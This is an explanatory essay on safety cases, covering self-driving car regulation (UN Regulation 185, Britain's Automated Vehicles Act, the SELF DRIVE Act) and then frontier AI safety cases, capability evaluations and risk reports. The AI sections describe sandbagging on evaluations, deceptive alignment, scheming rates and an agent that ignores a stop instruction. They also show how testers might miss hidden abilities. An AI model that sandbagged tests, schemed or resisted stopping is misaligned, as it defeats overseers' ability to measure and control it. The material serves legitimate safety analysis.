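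Another reply is that people can be responsible for an earlier decision even if they could not foresee its exact result. Nobody at Uber could have predicted that the software would switch between "vehicle" and "bicycle" that night. But Uber knew its software made mistakes and still chose to remove safeguards. I find this reply convincing for Tempe, where responsibility was badly assigned but not missing. It is less convincing when a hospital has carefully tested and monitored a program, and the program still fails in a way nobody had reason to expect.

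A law can also hold a company liable for harm without deciding whether anyone is morally to blame. Habli and colleagues deliberately left out legal liability. Legal rules can determine who must pay compensation or correct a fault, which may matter most to injured patients, but they don't determine when a doctor is right to trust the program.

### Claims about people

A safety case can include claims about people, such as that a named person is responsible for the remaining risk and has the power to stop the system. These claims can be tested just as claims about software can. Appointment letters and the responsibility matrices that auditors use to record who does what are weak evidence that the person has this power. A drill in which that person shuts the system down is better evidence. After the Tempe crash, Uber let any employee request a halt to testing, but a request leaves the decision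 with somebody else. The chief bridge engineer who accepts the risk of CrackSort would also lack the power to stop it if only the council's IT department could switch it off. A clinical safety officer in a hospital needs this power too, because without it the post may only provide another person to blame.

Another claim could be that the risk owner accepted the residual risk in writing, knowing which safeguards were in place. Uber had a reason for each of its decisions, including a technical reason for disabling Volvo's braking and an operational reason for removing the second employee. But a manager might well have refused to sign a proper record, which would have listed together the software that did not expect people to cross outside crosswalks, the delayed braking, the lack of backup from Volvo's system, the single operator, and the few checks on whether that operator was watching.

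The safety case also needs to claim that the company tells regulators every material fact in words and corrects its reports as it learns more. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior safety officer or engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve every crash report. An assessor could test the claim by comparing what employees knew at a given hour with what the company told its regulator, a test Cruise would have failed by the end of its first meeting with NHTSA.

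Early findings are often wrong, but a company can label them as provisional. It is harder to solve the problem that a frank statement may later help someone sue the company, which is one reason to keep some investigations separate from lawsuits. American law bars NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages, so NTSB investigators can look for causes without deciding who should pay.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

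The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 turns several of these claims into legal duties. Before a car can count as self-driving on British roads, a company, usually its manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how it drives. This company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, must be of good repute, have enough money to meet its obligations, and keep the car safe and legal after the sale.

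A person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, but must still be fit to drive and must take over when the car gives a proper warning. If a journey has no user-in-charge, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems.

The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give false safety information to the authorities or withhold it, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Each company must nominate an individual who can be personally liable, so a company could not easily leave its crash reports to a paralegal, as Cruise did. Special inspectors will investigate crashes to find their causes, without assigning blame.

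Most of this is not yet in operation. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the main scheme depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government brought forward a separate permit scheme for pilot taxi and bus services to spring 2026, and said it expected to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

Even then, the Act would not protect someone in Vasquez's position, because the driver's immunity covers only authorised vehicles and Uber's car was a prototype. Safety drivers in British trials will remain legally responsible for cars whose software is still under development, so their employers' safety cases need to show that a person can do the job.

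## The 2026 UN rules for automated driving: safety cases in law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act settles which company is responsible for a self-driving car, but the technical requirements for the car will probably draw heavily on United Nations rules, according to *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (Gardner, 2026). The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), where governments agree on common vehicle standards, adopted those rules on 24 June 2026. Waymo writes its safety case voluntarily, but companies will need one before they can sell a self-driving car in Europe, Japan and other places that apply the new rules.

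### One set of rules, two treaties

WP.29 voted on the rules twice because the main car-making countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose parties include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part in its vote, which was unanimous, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Thirteen countries voted for the rules under the 1998 agreement.

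The requirements are the same, but their legal force differs. Most countries in the 1958 agreement use type approval, in which a public authority examines a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. An approval from one country is valid in the others. The United States and Canada use self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet national standards and no authority approves them first.

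Under the 1998 agreement, the global regulation is only a template. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt it, and must tell WP.29 why if it cannot. China is preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, predicts that the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own law.

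Mutual recognition makes trade easier, but it makes other countries rely heavily on whichever authority approves a car first. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the UN commission that hosts WP.29, records a January exchange about this. Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive a car approved elsewhere. Britain replied that it applied only to those that grant approvals. So a country could admit a car without anyone able to assess its safety case, and a manufacturer with a weak safety case would have reason to seek a lenient authority.

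### When the rules take effect

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected date roughly a month away, while a UNECE official told the news agency AFP that the rules would start in January 2027.

Regulation No. 185 should take effect on about 30 January 2027. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than one-fifth of the parties do so. With 62 parties, 13 would have to object to stop it, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. An individual country can still stay out by objecting or by giving notice that it does not intend to apply the regulation from that date.

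The global regulation has no equivalent date. WP.29 established it by the June vote, but it does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. Canada, for example, held a consultation in spring 2026 and still has to change its vehicle standards (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*).

### What a manufacturer has to show

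The rules cover cars that do all the driving within set conditions, including those that may prompt a person to take over. They do not cover driver assistance such as lane keeping. Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in use.

Suppose, for example, that a company wants approval for a driverless taxi in a city where tram passengers have to cross a lane of traffic to board. One hazard is that the taxi hits somebody running to catch a tram.

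The company first needs a safety management system, meaning its standing processes for finding and controlling risks. According to Sidley, this system must cover development, production and use on the road, and undergo regular internal and external audits. An auditor could ask who is responsible for the tram-stop hazard and whether that person reviewed the latest software update. Sandhu and colleagues add that the duties apply to suppliers and software developers.

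The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. A manufacturer can simulate a million people running for trams, far more than it could meet in road tests, but the results are of little use if the simulated people always look before stepping out. The manufacturer therefore has to show that its simulator is credible and that it understands the simulator's limits. It could, for example, compare simulated passengers with film of real ones. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests if they are not satisfied.

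The safety case brings this evidence together in an argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. It must define the operational design domain, including the area, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. Inside Global Tech (2026) expects regulators to audit the company's scenario analysis to check that it covers conditions the company could reasonably foresee. An analysis that leaves out this city's tram stops should fail that audit.

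Most of the performance requirements are in words, not numbers. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to make it less severe. Uber's test car in Tempe would have broken the second requirement, because its software did not brake hard when braking could reduce the force of an impact but not prevent it.

After approval, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the design domain, so the authority could notice repeated emergency stops at trams before anyone was hurt. The car must also carry a tamper-protected recorder that produces data in a standard format, and the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret it. California's regulator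 depended on Cruise's own account of a crash. With the recorder's data, a regulator would be less dependent on the company's account, although not fully independent of it.

The rules also assume that a car does not learn while it drives, because such learning could soon put its safety case out of date. Manufacturers can still change the software through controlled updates.

### The competent and careful driver

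The rules require a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, but they do not define this standard with a number. Waymo's cars have a low crash rate compared with average drivers, but that would not be enough to prove that they meet this harder standard.

UNECE is preparing guidance on how to apply the rules. Its May draft, *ADS* (2026), adds explanations and examples but no new duties. Later draft wording in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the driver as a general concept for comparison. Under this wording, manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept and take account of national differences. They may compare the car with a reference driver, compare it with the behaviour expected of a good driver, or combine several approaches. No approach is presumed to be better than the others.

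The choice can decide whether a car passes. Suppose the taxi is travelling at 50 km/h past a waiting tram when a passenger steps out 20 metres ahead. The company's reference driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. The distance needed to stop is the speed times the reaction time, plus the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate:

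- At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), the driver travels about 14 metres before braking and another 14 while braking. The total is 28 metres, so the reference driver hits the passenger.
- At 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), the two distances are about 8 and 5 metres. The total is 13 metres, so the driver stops in time.

If the company starts its reference driver at the taxi's speed, the taxi can hit the passenger and still do no worse than the human. A comparison based on behaviour would give the opposite result, because a careful driver would have slowed down on seeing the tram. The reference driver is useful for judging how a vehicle responds to an emergency, but the vehicle can compare well despite poor decisions that led to the emergency. A manufacturer that relied on this method alone would need to justify the starting speed of each test.

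If the final guidance keeps this wording, an assessor could not reject a safety case just because of which approach it used, or because the predicted crash rate was above a fixed limit, since the rules set none. But the assessor could reject one that gave no reason for the reference driver's reaction time. The draft wants companies to select, process and interpret data about human drivers appropriately, so records from a warm, dry city would be a poor basis for a claim about winter in Oslo. An untested simulator or a missing scenario would also be a good reason to reject a safety case.

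All of these are judgements about the quality of an argument. Two competent assessors could reach different decisions on the same safety case, and a refusal would be harder to defend than one based on a failed brake test. A fixed threshold would be easier to apply, but a manufacturer's system could meet it and still have a dangerous fault that the threshold did not measure. The guidance is meant to make decisions more consistent, and worked examples of failed safety cases would probably help more than further definitions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA wants people to treat the rules as a beginning, not as definitive validation of the technology.

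### The SELF DRIVE Act

The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving. On 5 February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* in the House. The bill would ban the sale of an automated driving system unless its manufacturer had developed a safety case.

The safety case must include the hardware and software, the operational design domain, the hazard analysis, and the manufacturer's acceptance criteria. It must also explain how the car responds to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, and how it follows local traffic law. By 30 September 2027, NHTSA would have to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of the system.

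Representative Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee that considered the bill, offered a replacement text dated 8 February, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026). It is unclear whether the subcommittee adopted it. The table compares both texts with the UN regulation.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | SELF DRIVE Act as introduced | Replacement text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | No unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury | The system "meets the need for motor vehicle safety" |
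| Safety management system | Required, with audits | Not in the list of contents | Optional part of the safety case |
| Control of software changes | Required | Not in the list of contents | Optional part of the safety case |
| Monitoring in use | Required | Crash and mileage reports | Crash and mileage reports; other monitoring is an optional part of the safety case |
| Outside review before sale | By an approval authority | None required | None required |

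The new wording of the main claim may matter less than it seems, because federal law already defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk. The optional items matter more, because a company could leave out how it checks updates and what it watches for on the road and still have a complete safety case.

Under both texts, NHTSA would see a safety case only if it asked for one. An earlier draft may have gone further. Smart Cities Dive reported that the version Congress discussed in January would require companies to submit their safety cases to the agency. NHTSA could also set "objective content requirements" and a procedure for manufacturers to certify that they had completed a safety case. An official can check objectively whether a document contains a hazard analysis, but deciding whether the analysis is any good takes judgement. Haddon-Cave criticised military auditors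 for doing only the first kind of check.

The subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11, as Briceno (2026) reported in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. By June the full committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement on it, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. The committee also left major driverless-car provisions out of its separate vehicle safety bill, though its leaders hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to a large transport package. That package was still in dispute in mid-November, as Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*. The Act had not become law by 30 September, its deadline for a national crash database.

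The transport package already contains a safety case requirement for driverless trucks and buses. Manufacturers would have to show that a vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. Another House committee approved the package by 62 votes to 2, but the vote is weak evidence of support for safety cases because the members were also voting on $580 billion for roads, bridges and public transport.

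### Flexibility, speed and one national rule

Supporters of safety cases point out that driverless cars differ too much for a single set of design rules. One company may rely on laser sensors and another on cameras, and a safety case lets each explain why its design is safe. Self-certification is also quick, because a company that finds a fault can correct it without waiting for an authority to approve the new software. A national rule would also spare companies from satisfying each state separately. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo and others pushed for the bill despite union opposition. Bilirakis argued that the technology could save lives by reducing human error.

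These are good reasons for a national rule and for flexible methods, but they don't show that companies should certify their own safety cases. Self-certification suits a standard with a repeatable test. If a manufacturer declares that its brakes stop a car within a certain distance, NHTSA can buy the car and measure the stopping distance. A manufacturer that certifies a safety case is vouching for its own argument, which nobody can check by measuring one car.

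The bill would also weaken the states' ability to act if the federal government did not. A state could no longer demand its own crash reports, or ban the sale of a driverless car whose manufacturer had developed a safety case, even if NHTSA had never read it. States would keep control of traffic law, registration and insurance, and injured people could still sue. The replacement text would also preserve state powers over how vehicles operate, but only where these are unrelated to the design or performance of the driving system. If California again tried to suspend a company after a crash like Cruise's, a court would probably have to decide whether the suspension was related to the system's design or performance.

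NHTSA is also working on a more traditional kind of rule. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests that let manufacturers know for certain whether a vehicle passes. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA aims to finish before the end of President Trump's current term. The plan follows several failures in situations that human drivers commonly face. Waymo, for example, recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway driving after some of its cars drove through construction zones at speed.

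Such tests would complement safety cases well. The result of a test of stopping for a school bus is hard to dispute, but the test covers only a hazard that somebody has already thought of. A safety case should make the manufacturer look for other hazards, and a regulator could then write tests for the most serious ones.

### What a useful review would involve

A law that requires a safety case can still produce only paperwork, as happened with the Nimrod. To avoid this, someone outside the company needs to read the safety case before the car carries the public, with access to the supporting evidence and the power to refuse or limit the launch. The reviewer should also check a few important claims directly, for example by choosing some simulated scenes with tram passengers and repeating them on a test track. A written decision would help other authorities judge whether to rely on the review.

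Type approval provides an occasion for this kind of review but does not ensure that it is thorough. In America, the SELF DRIVE Act would not prevent such a review. NHTSA could use its power to request safety cases before every major launch instead of waiting for a crash. It could not refuse approval, because none would be required, but it could open a defect investigation or seek a recall. Whether it did so would depend largely on its staff and budget.

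Frequent updates make safety cases harder to review. A company that released new software every four weeks would produce 13 versions a year, and no regulator could read 13 full safety cases from every manufacturer. A regulator could read the first one closely, then concentrate on what each update changed, which earlier tests still applied and what the cars had done on the road since. It would need the company's records of software changes and its monitoring results, but the replacement text would let a company leave both out of its safety case.

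## General-purpose AI models: arguing from what a model cannot do

A driverless taxi has an operational design domain, such as the streets of one city in dry weather. A general-purpose AI model has no domain that narrow, so its developer needs an argument that holds for almost any use. The simplest such argument, called an inability argument, is that the model is not capable of causing serious harm.

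Safety cases were extended to general-purpose AI models in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments into four types, which they illustrated with reasons a diamond might be safe from a robber: the robber is a baby (inability), he is in jail (control), he does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security company says the diamond is safe (deference). They expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as models became more powerful.

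*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explained how a safety case would fit with the policies AI companies already had. A company's safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the scores at which it will add protections. The company could follow its framework and still release a dangerous model if it had set those scores too high. A safety case therefore also has to justify the framework, by arguing that a model below those scores is safe enough to release.

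In August 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) announced its research on safety cases. At the time, AISI thought existing models lacked the capabilities that would pose certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to rule those risks out.

Developers cannot rule out catastrophes by waiting to see whether they happen. Buhl and colleagues give, as one example of an acceptance criterion, a chance below one in 10 million per year that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, confirming that from experience would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. Clymer and colleagues give a much looser example, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the whole period of use, but one release cannot confirm that either, so developers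 have to argue from what the model can do.

### The cyber template

In November 2024, researchers from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a template for one part of such a safety case, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). They chose hacking because security experts already understood the threats fairly well. The template argues that an imaginary model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if released. The researchers did not put a number on "unacceptable" because they thought that nobody could yet measure the risk reliably and that a number would suggest more rigour than the evidence allowed.

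Inability here means what the system cannot do even without any safeguards. A model that could help someone attack a power station but refuses does not count as unable.

The developer starts with a risk model, which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. This person might be a data analyst who has no security training but can spend up to $1,000 and several weeks on the attack. The model gives "uplift" if it makes this person as effective as somebody in a higher tier. The next tier up is a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. The developer examines at least the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

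Testers can't ask a model to attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises meant to predict success at the dangerous task. The template uses capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set of puzzles tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. To interpret the scores, the developer needs to know how well people at each skill level do without the model.

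Suppose a company has 50 puzzles about finding flaws. Non-experts with only a web search solve 6 on average and apprentices solve 20, so the company sets its threshold at 20. It then tests the model in three ways. Non-experts who can chat with the model solve 10. The model solves 12 when it works alone as an agent with tools to run commands, and 14 when a person gives it occasional hints. The company needs the agent tests as well as the chat test because an attacker with some programming skill could build an agent that does better than he would by asking the model questions.

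All three scores are below 20, but "the model failed our tests" is still some distance from "the model cannot do this". Goemans and colleagues call the move between such claims substitution: the writer replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, and must then argue that the two are similar enough. For this company, the argument would run as follows:

| Claim | Why it should follow from the one above | What would undermine it |
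|---|---|---|
| The model solved at most 14 of the 50 puzzles | This is the test result | Scoring errors |
| The model cannot solve 20 | The testers got the best out of it | Weak prompts or tools, or a model that hides its ability |
| The model cannot give a non-expert an apprentice's skill at finding real flaws | The puzzles predict success against real systems | Missing or unrealistic puzzles |
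| The model poses no unacceptable risk of known kinds of attack | The company has tested the easiest of these attacks | An easy attack that the company did not know about |
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The company would notice and stop new kinds of attack in time | Damage that spreads faster than the company can respond |

The template treats every claim as true or false, although it suggests that developers should eventually attach probabilities. If the company were 90% sure of each of the four inferences in the table, and its doubts were independent, it could be only 66% sure that all four held. The model might still be harmless if one failed, but the company would not have shown that it was.

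### How the argument can fail

Developers usually hope for a high score on a test, but here a low score lets the company release its product, so its testers may be tempted to stop too early. They should keep improving the prompts and tools, and train the model on worked solutions, until further effort makes little difference. How far they need to go depends on the attacker. A government's hackers may have private collections of software flaws that would be better training material than anything the testers have. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds for that reason, and the imaginary company's 14 is uncomfortably close to 20.

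Evaluators also have to give the model enough attempts. If it fails one puzzle 50 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 6%, and an attacker may be able to try hundreds of times.

Missing tasks are harder to deal with. Evaluators under commercial pressure could choose tasks that the model does badly on. Scoring tasks separately may also miss what a model can do when it combines skills. Some attack methods are secret, so a company may need a national cybersecurity agency's help to know what to test. Outside experts can review the choice of tasks, but they can't easily prove that it is complete. Goemans and colleagues recognise that the definition of uplift also leaves a gap, because it covers skill but not the number of attacks. A gang that used the model to attack a hundred hospitals instead of ten, with no more skill than before, would show no uplift.

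A model might also deliberately underperform when tested, which researchers call "sandbagging". Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of this, but covered it anyway because later models might be. The main check is to train the model on correct solutions and see whether its score jumps. Clymer and colleagues warn that this could miss a hidden ability if the model knows a different method from the one in the solutions, if the solutions are too few or too alike, if the training goes wrong, or if a very advanced model resists it. They add that researchers do not understand well when the check works.

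A model can also improve after release, as people write better tools for it or train it further, and then pass tests it used to fail. Buhl and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a buffer. In their sketch, the safety case covers a year of expected progress in prompts and tools, plus the gains from further training with more than a tenth of the original computing power. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case. Clymer and colleagues would also test easier versions of each task, to see how far the model is from doing the dangerous version. If progress is faster than expected, a company can withdraw a model that people use only through its servers, but it cannot recall one it has released for download.

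In its own account of the work, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, AISI accepts that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. An inability argument is therefore most convincing for models that few people were worried about. Small errors in the puzzles or the threshold matter little when a model scores 2 out of 50, but they could change the decision when it scores 18.

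### Claude Mythos Preview and the move to safeguards

Buhl and colleagues did not expect inability arguments to last, because models would eventually cross the dangerous thresholds if progress continued. Clymer and colleagues rated the argument "weak" for very capable systems, because a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also be able to do some of the dangerous things.

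For hacking, that point arrived in April 2026. Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because its hacking ability had improved sharply. They were to use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The template makes the same distinction between its two sets of puzzles. The unclear gain in finding flaws offers limited reassurance, since attackers can look up known flaws that a system's owners have not yet repaired.

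In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. A developer in this position can no longer argue that the model is unable to help an attacker. It has to argue that an attacker can't get that help from the product, which in general terms means supporting claims like these:

- The developer knows which kinds of request could lead to serious harm.
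- The safeguards stop nearly all of them.
- Skilled testers have tried to get past the safeguards about as hard as real attackers would.
- The developer quickly notices people who do get past and cuts them off.
- Nobody can steal the model and run it without the safeguards.

Inability and safeguards arguments also need different evidence. To support an inability argument, testers try to make the model perform as well as possible. For a safeguards argument, they also have to try to defeat the protections, and Clymer and colleagues point out that users may together spend far more effort on this than the evaluators did.

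The claim that a company detects misuse quickly can matter as much as the claim that its safeguards block harmful requests. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%, although the person may open another account. A safety case that reported only the 99% would omit the number of attempts a person can make, which strongly affects the risk.

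AISI notes that a developer relying on safeguards against misuse must still show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally, because a filter on users' requests offers little protection against what the model does on its own initiative.

### The York critique

At York, Feakins and colleagues make three main criticisms of this line of work.

They object first that the writers concentrate on release. Clymer and colleagues say they "specifically focus on deployment decisions", and their safety case covers a fixed period of use. A developer that starts its safety case after training has few choices left, as in the late safety cases that Kelly criticised. It can add a filter, but it can't easily undo a decision about training data.

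The second criticism concerns hazard analysis. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, which they illustrate with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a fault such as goal misspecification, in which developers train a model towards a goal they did not intend, becomes a hazard only once somebody expects it to cost billions. An engineer would normally enter the fault in the hazard log as soon as anyone noticed it. Starting from catastrophe also leaves out lesser harms, such as the psychological damage a model might do by flattering a vulnerable user.

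Their third complaint is about the cyber template's claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The template supports this claim directly with three pieces of evidence: the developer monitors for new attacks, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can take the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues rightly object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. Monitoring cannot show that a model poses no risk. It could support the weaker claim that the developer would stop a new kind of attack before it did unacceptable damage, but only with an argument about how fast the damage would spread. Goemans and colleagues list fast-moving harm and the commercial pressure against withdrawing a product as defeaters, but they leave both unanswered.

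The York team's alternative begins with the goal that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It then lists the hazardous events that could defeat that goal and, for each event, the controls the developer applied during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each control. The team works through two events: a model helping somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well only because it is waiting for a chance to pursue other goals.

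For weapons, they trace the danger to the training data, which is too large for a developer to remove everything relevant. The developer then trains the model on human feedback to behave acceptably, finds this imperfect, and adds training in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner must accept the remaining risk and the side effects, since training on human feedback can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

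A developer could apply the same structure to hacking:

| Stage | Question for the developer | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Development | What did it change when hacking scores began to rise? | Dated test results and records of training decisions |
| Deployment | Who can use the model, and what stops them misusing it? | Attempts by outside testers to defeat the safeguards |
| After release | Are the safeguards working as well as the tests predicted? | Misuse reports, response times and repeat tests after updates |

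This is a better plan for a whole safety case than the cyber template, but it gives less detail on the hard inferences. It does not explain how to infer from a failed puzzle that a model lacks an ability. It can also leave the acceptable level of risk undecided. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. Nobody could judge that until the developer explained how often the tested situations arise in ordinary use. The York case study also takes its two hazardous events from earlier sketches by the researchers it criticises, so it does not demonstrate the hazard analysis that it recommends.

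### What defenders can answer

Some of the criticism is too broad, because Buhl and colleagues do describe a safety case that lasts for the whole life of a model. They want developers to sketch the argument during design, use the sketch to decide on measures such as filtering the training data, and keep records as they go. After release, developers would track whether each safeguard worked as often as predicted in the safety case, and revise the case when somebody found a new way around a safeguard. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this passage but consider it brief.

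The earlier writers also did some hazard analysis. Clymer and colleagues based their framework on failure modes and effects analysis, a standard engineering technique for working out how each part of a system could fail. The cyber template's risk models are a hazard analysis for one kind of harm, and Goemans and colleagues suggest established techniques for finding others. They present the template as one part of a safety case, and AISI says that a full one would also need arguments about staff training and safety culture. The template also gives explicit arguments for its main steps, from overall cyber risk down to the test results, although several of its lower claims rest directly on evidence, like the one the York team singled out.

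A defender could also say that a model's history matters less for an inability argument than for other kinds of safety argument. If a model can't find software flaws, it makes little difference whether its developers were careful or lucky. That reply was reasonable in 2024, but it is much weaker for a model that can find them, because its safety then depends on the developer's choices about training, access and monitoring. The York critique has therefore become more important since the strongest models crossed the threshold.

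### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse. According to Feakins and colleagues, he wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. He prefers risk reports, and titled his 2025 post *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. A company can conclude in a risk report that its risks are high, but if it reaches that conclusion while writing a safety case, it has failed at the task. This is Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, applied to companies in a hurry to release their next model.

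Joshua Clymer, by contrast, says that thinking about safety cases improved his own understanding of how to reduce AI risks. In remarks quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, he expects clearer thinking among researchers to be their main benefit. He noticed, for example, that a fault can be too rare to appear in tests but still appear in use. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 requests, a test of 10,000 requests will probably miss the fault. At 10 million requests a day, it would occur about 100 times.

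Both may be right, because an employee writing an argument for a launch next month lacks a researcher's freedom to find that it fails. To address this, Clymer and colleagues propose that a separate team of outside experts write a "risk case" against the model, and that the regulator hear both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases after the Nimrod inquiry. But Haddon-Cave's risk case was meant to replace the safety case, not to challenge it, so that decision has little bearing on this proposal. The practical difficulty is that the outside team would need nearly as much access to the model as the developer has.

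### What counts as the system?

Austin Long, a member of the York research community, raises another objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). He doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply safety engineering to highly capable AI agents. Engineers start by defining the system, its operating context, its intended use and the harms to avoid. Long argues that for advanced AI, these steps raise unsolved scientific problems from "agent foundations", the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals.

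The system boundary separates what the designer is responsible for from the surrounding world. Long explains that if the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some risks, and if it is too large, the designer is responsible for things outside its control. The boundary is fairly clear for a car but can be less clear for an AI agent. For example, a company might give an agent an email account and a budget, and ask it to organise a conference. The agent writes a booking program, hires a second company's agent to run it, and persuades a hotel to change its cancellation policy. The booking program probably belongs inside the boundary, but it did not exist when the company wrote the safety case. It is harder to decide whether the second company's agent belongs inside.

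Intended use is just as vague, because "organise a conference" covers actions that nobody at the company had in mind. Safety engineers usually concentrate on harm from intended use and leave deliberate attacks to security specialists. That division doesn't suit the cyber template, which mainly addresses deliberate misuse of the model.

Researchers also disagree about what the harm is. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) finds that some use "loss of control" only for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary departures from intended behaviour, and Apollo Research treats it as a spectrum. If the conference agent was told to stop, ignored the instruction for ten minutes and then obeyed, that would count as a loss of control under a broad definition but not under the narrowest. Two companies could therefore report opposite conclusions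 about identical behaviour. California already requires the largest developers to publish frameworks that assess this risk, so the definition matters legally as well as scientifically.

An inability argument avoids part of Long's problem. If a model could not cause serious harm in any realistic setting, its developer would not need to know exactly where the system ended. A developer relying on safeguards would need to know, because a safeguard works only at a particular place and an agent may be able to act somewhere else.

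Developers can reduce the problem without waiting for a theory of agency. Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases for more capable models may have to cover specific applications instead of general release. The conference agent could have a fixed list of hotels, a spending limit and no permission to hire other agents. Its developer could then define and test the boundary, but the agent would be less useful to customers.

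## Company risk reports and the outsiders who check them

Most of the evidence for a developer's claim that its model is incapable of serious harm, or that its safeguards work, stays inside the company. Some developers publish risk reports that explain how dangerous they think their models are and why, and show a fuller version to independent reviewers. Anthropic's August 2026 report is worth studying because METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed part of it with unusual access and disagreed with it.

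### What Anthropic claimed

The August report, Anthropic's second, ran to 186 pages and covered February to July 2026. Anthropic rated no category of risk above "low", but it raised two ratings, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These were for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. It had not noticed the gap when it wrote the previous report.

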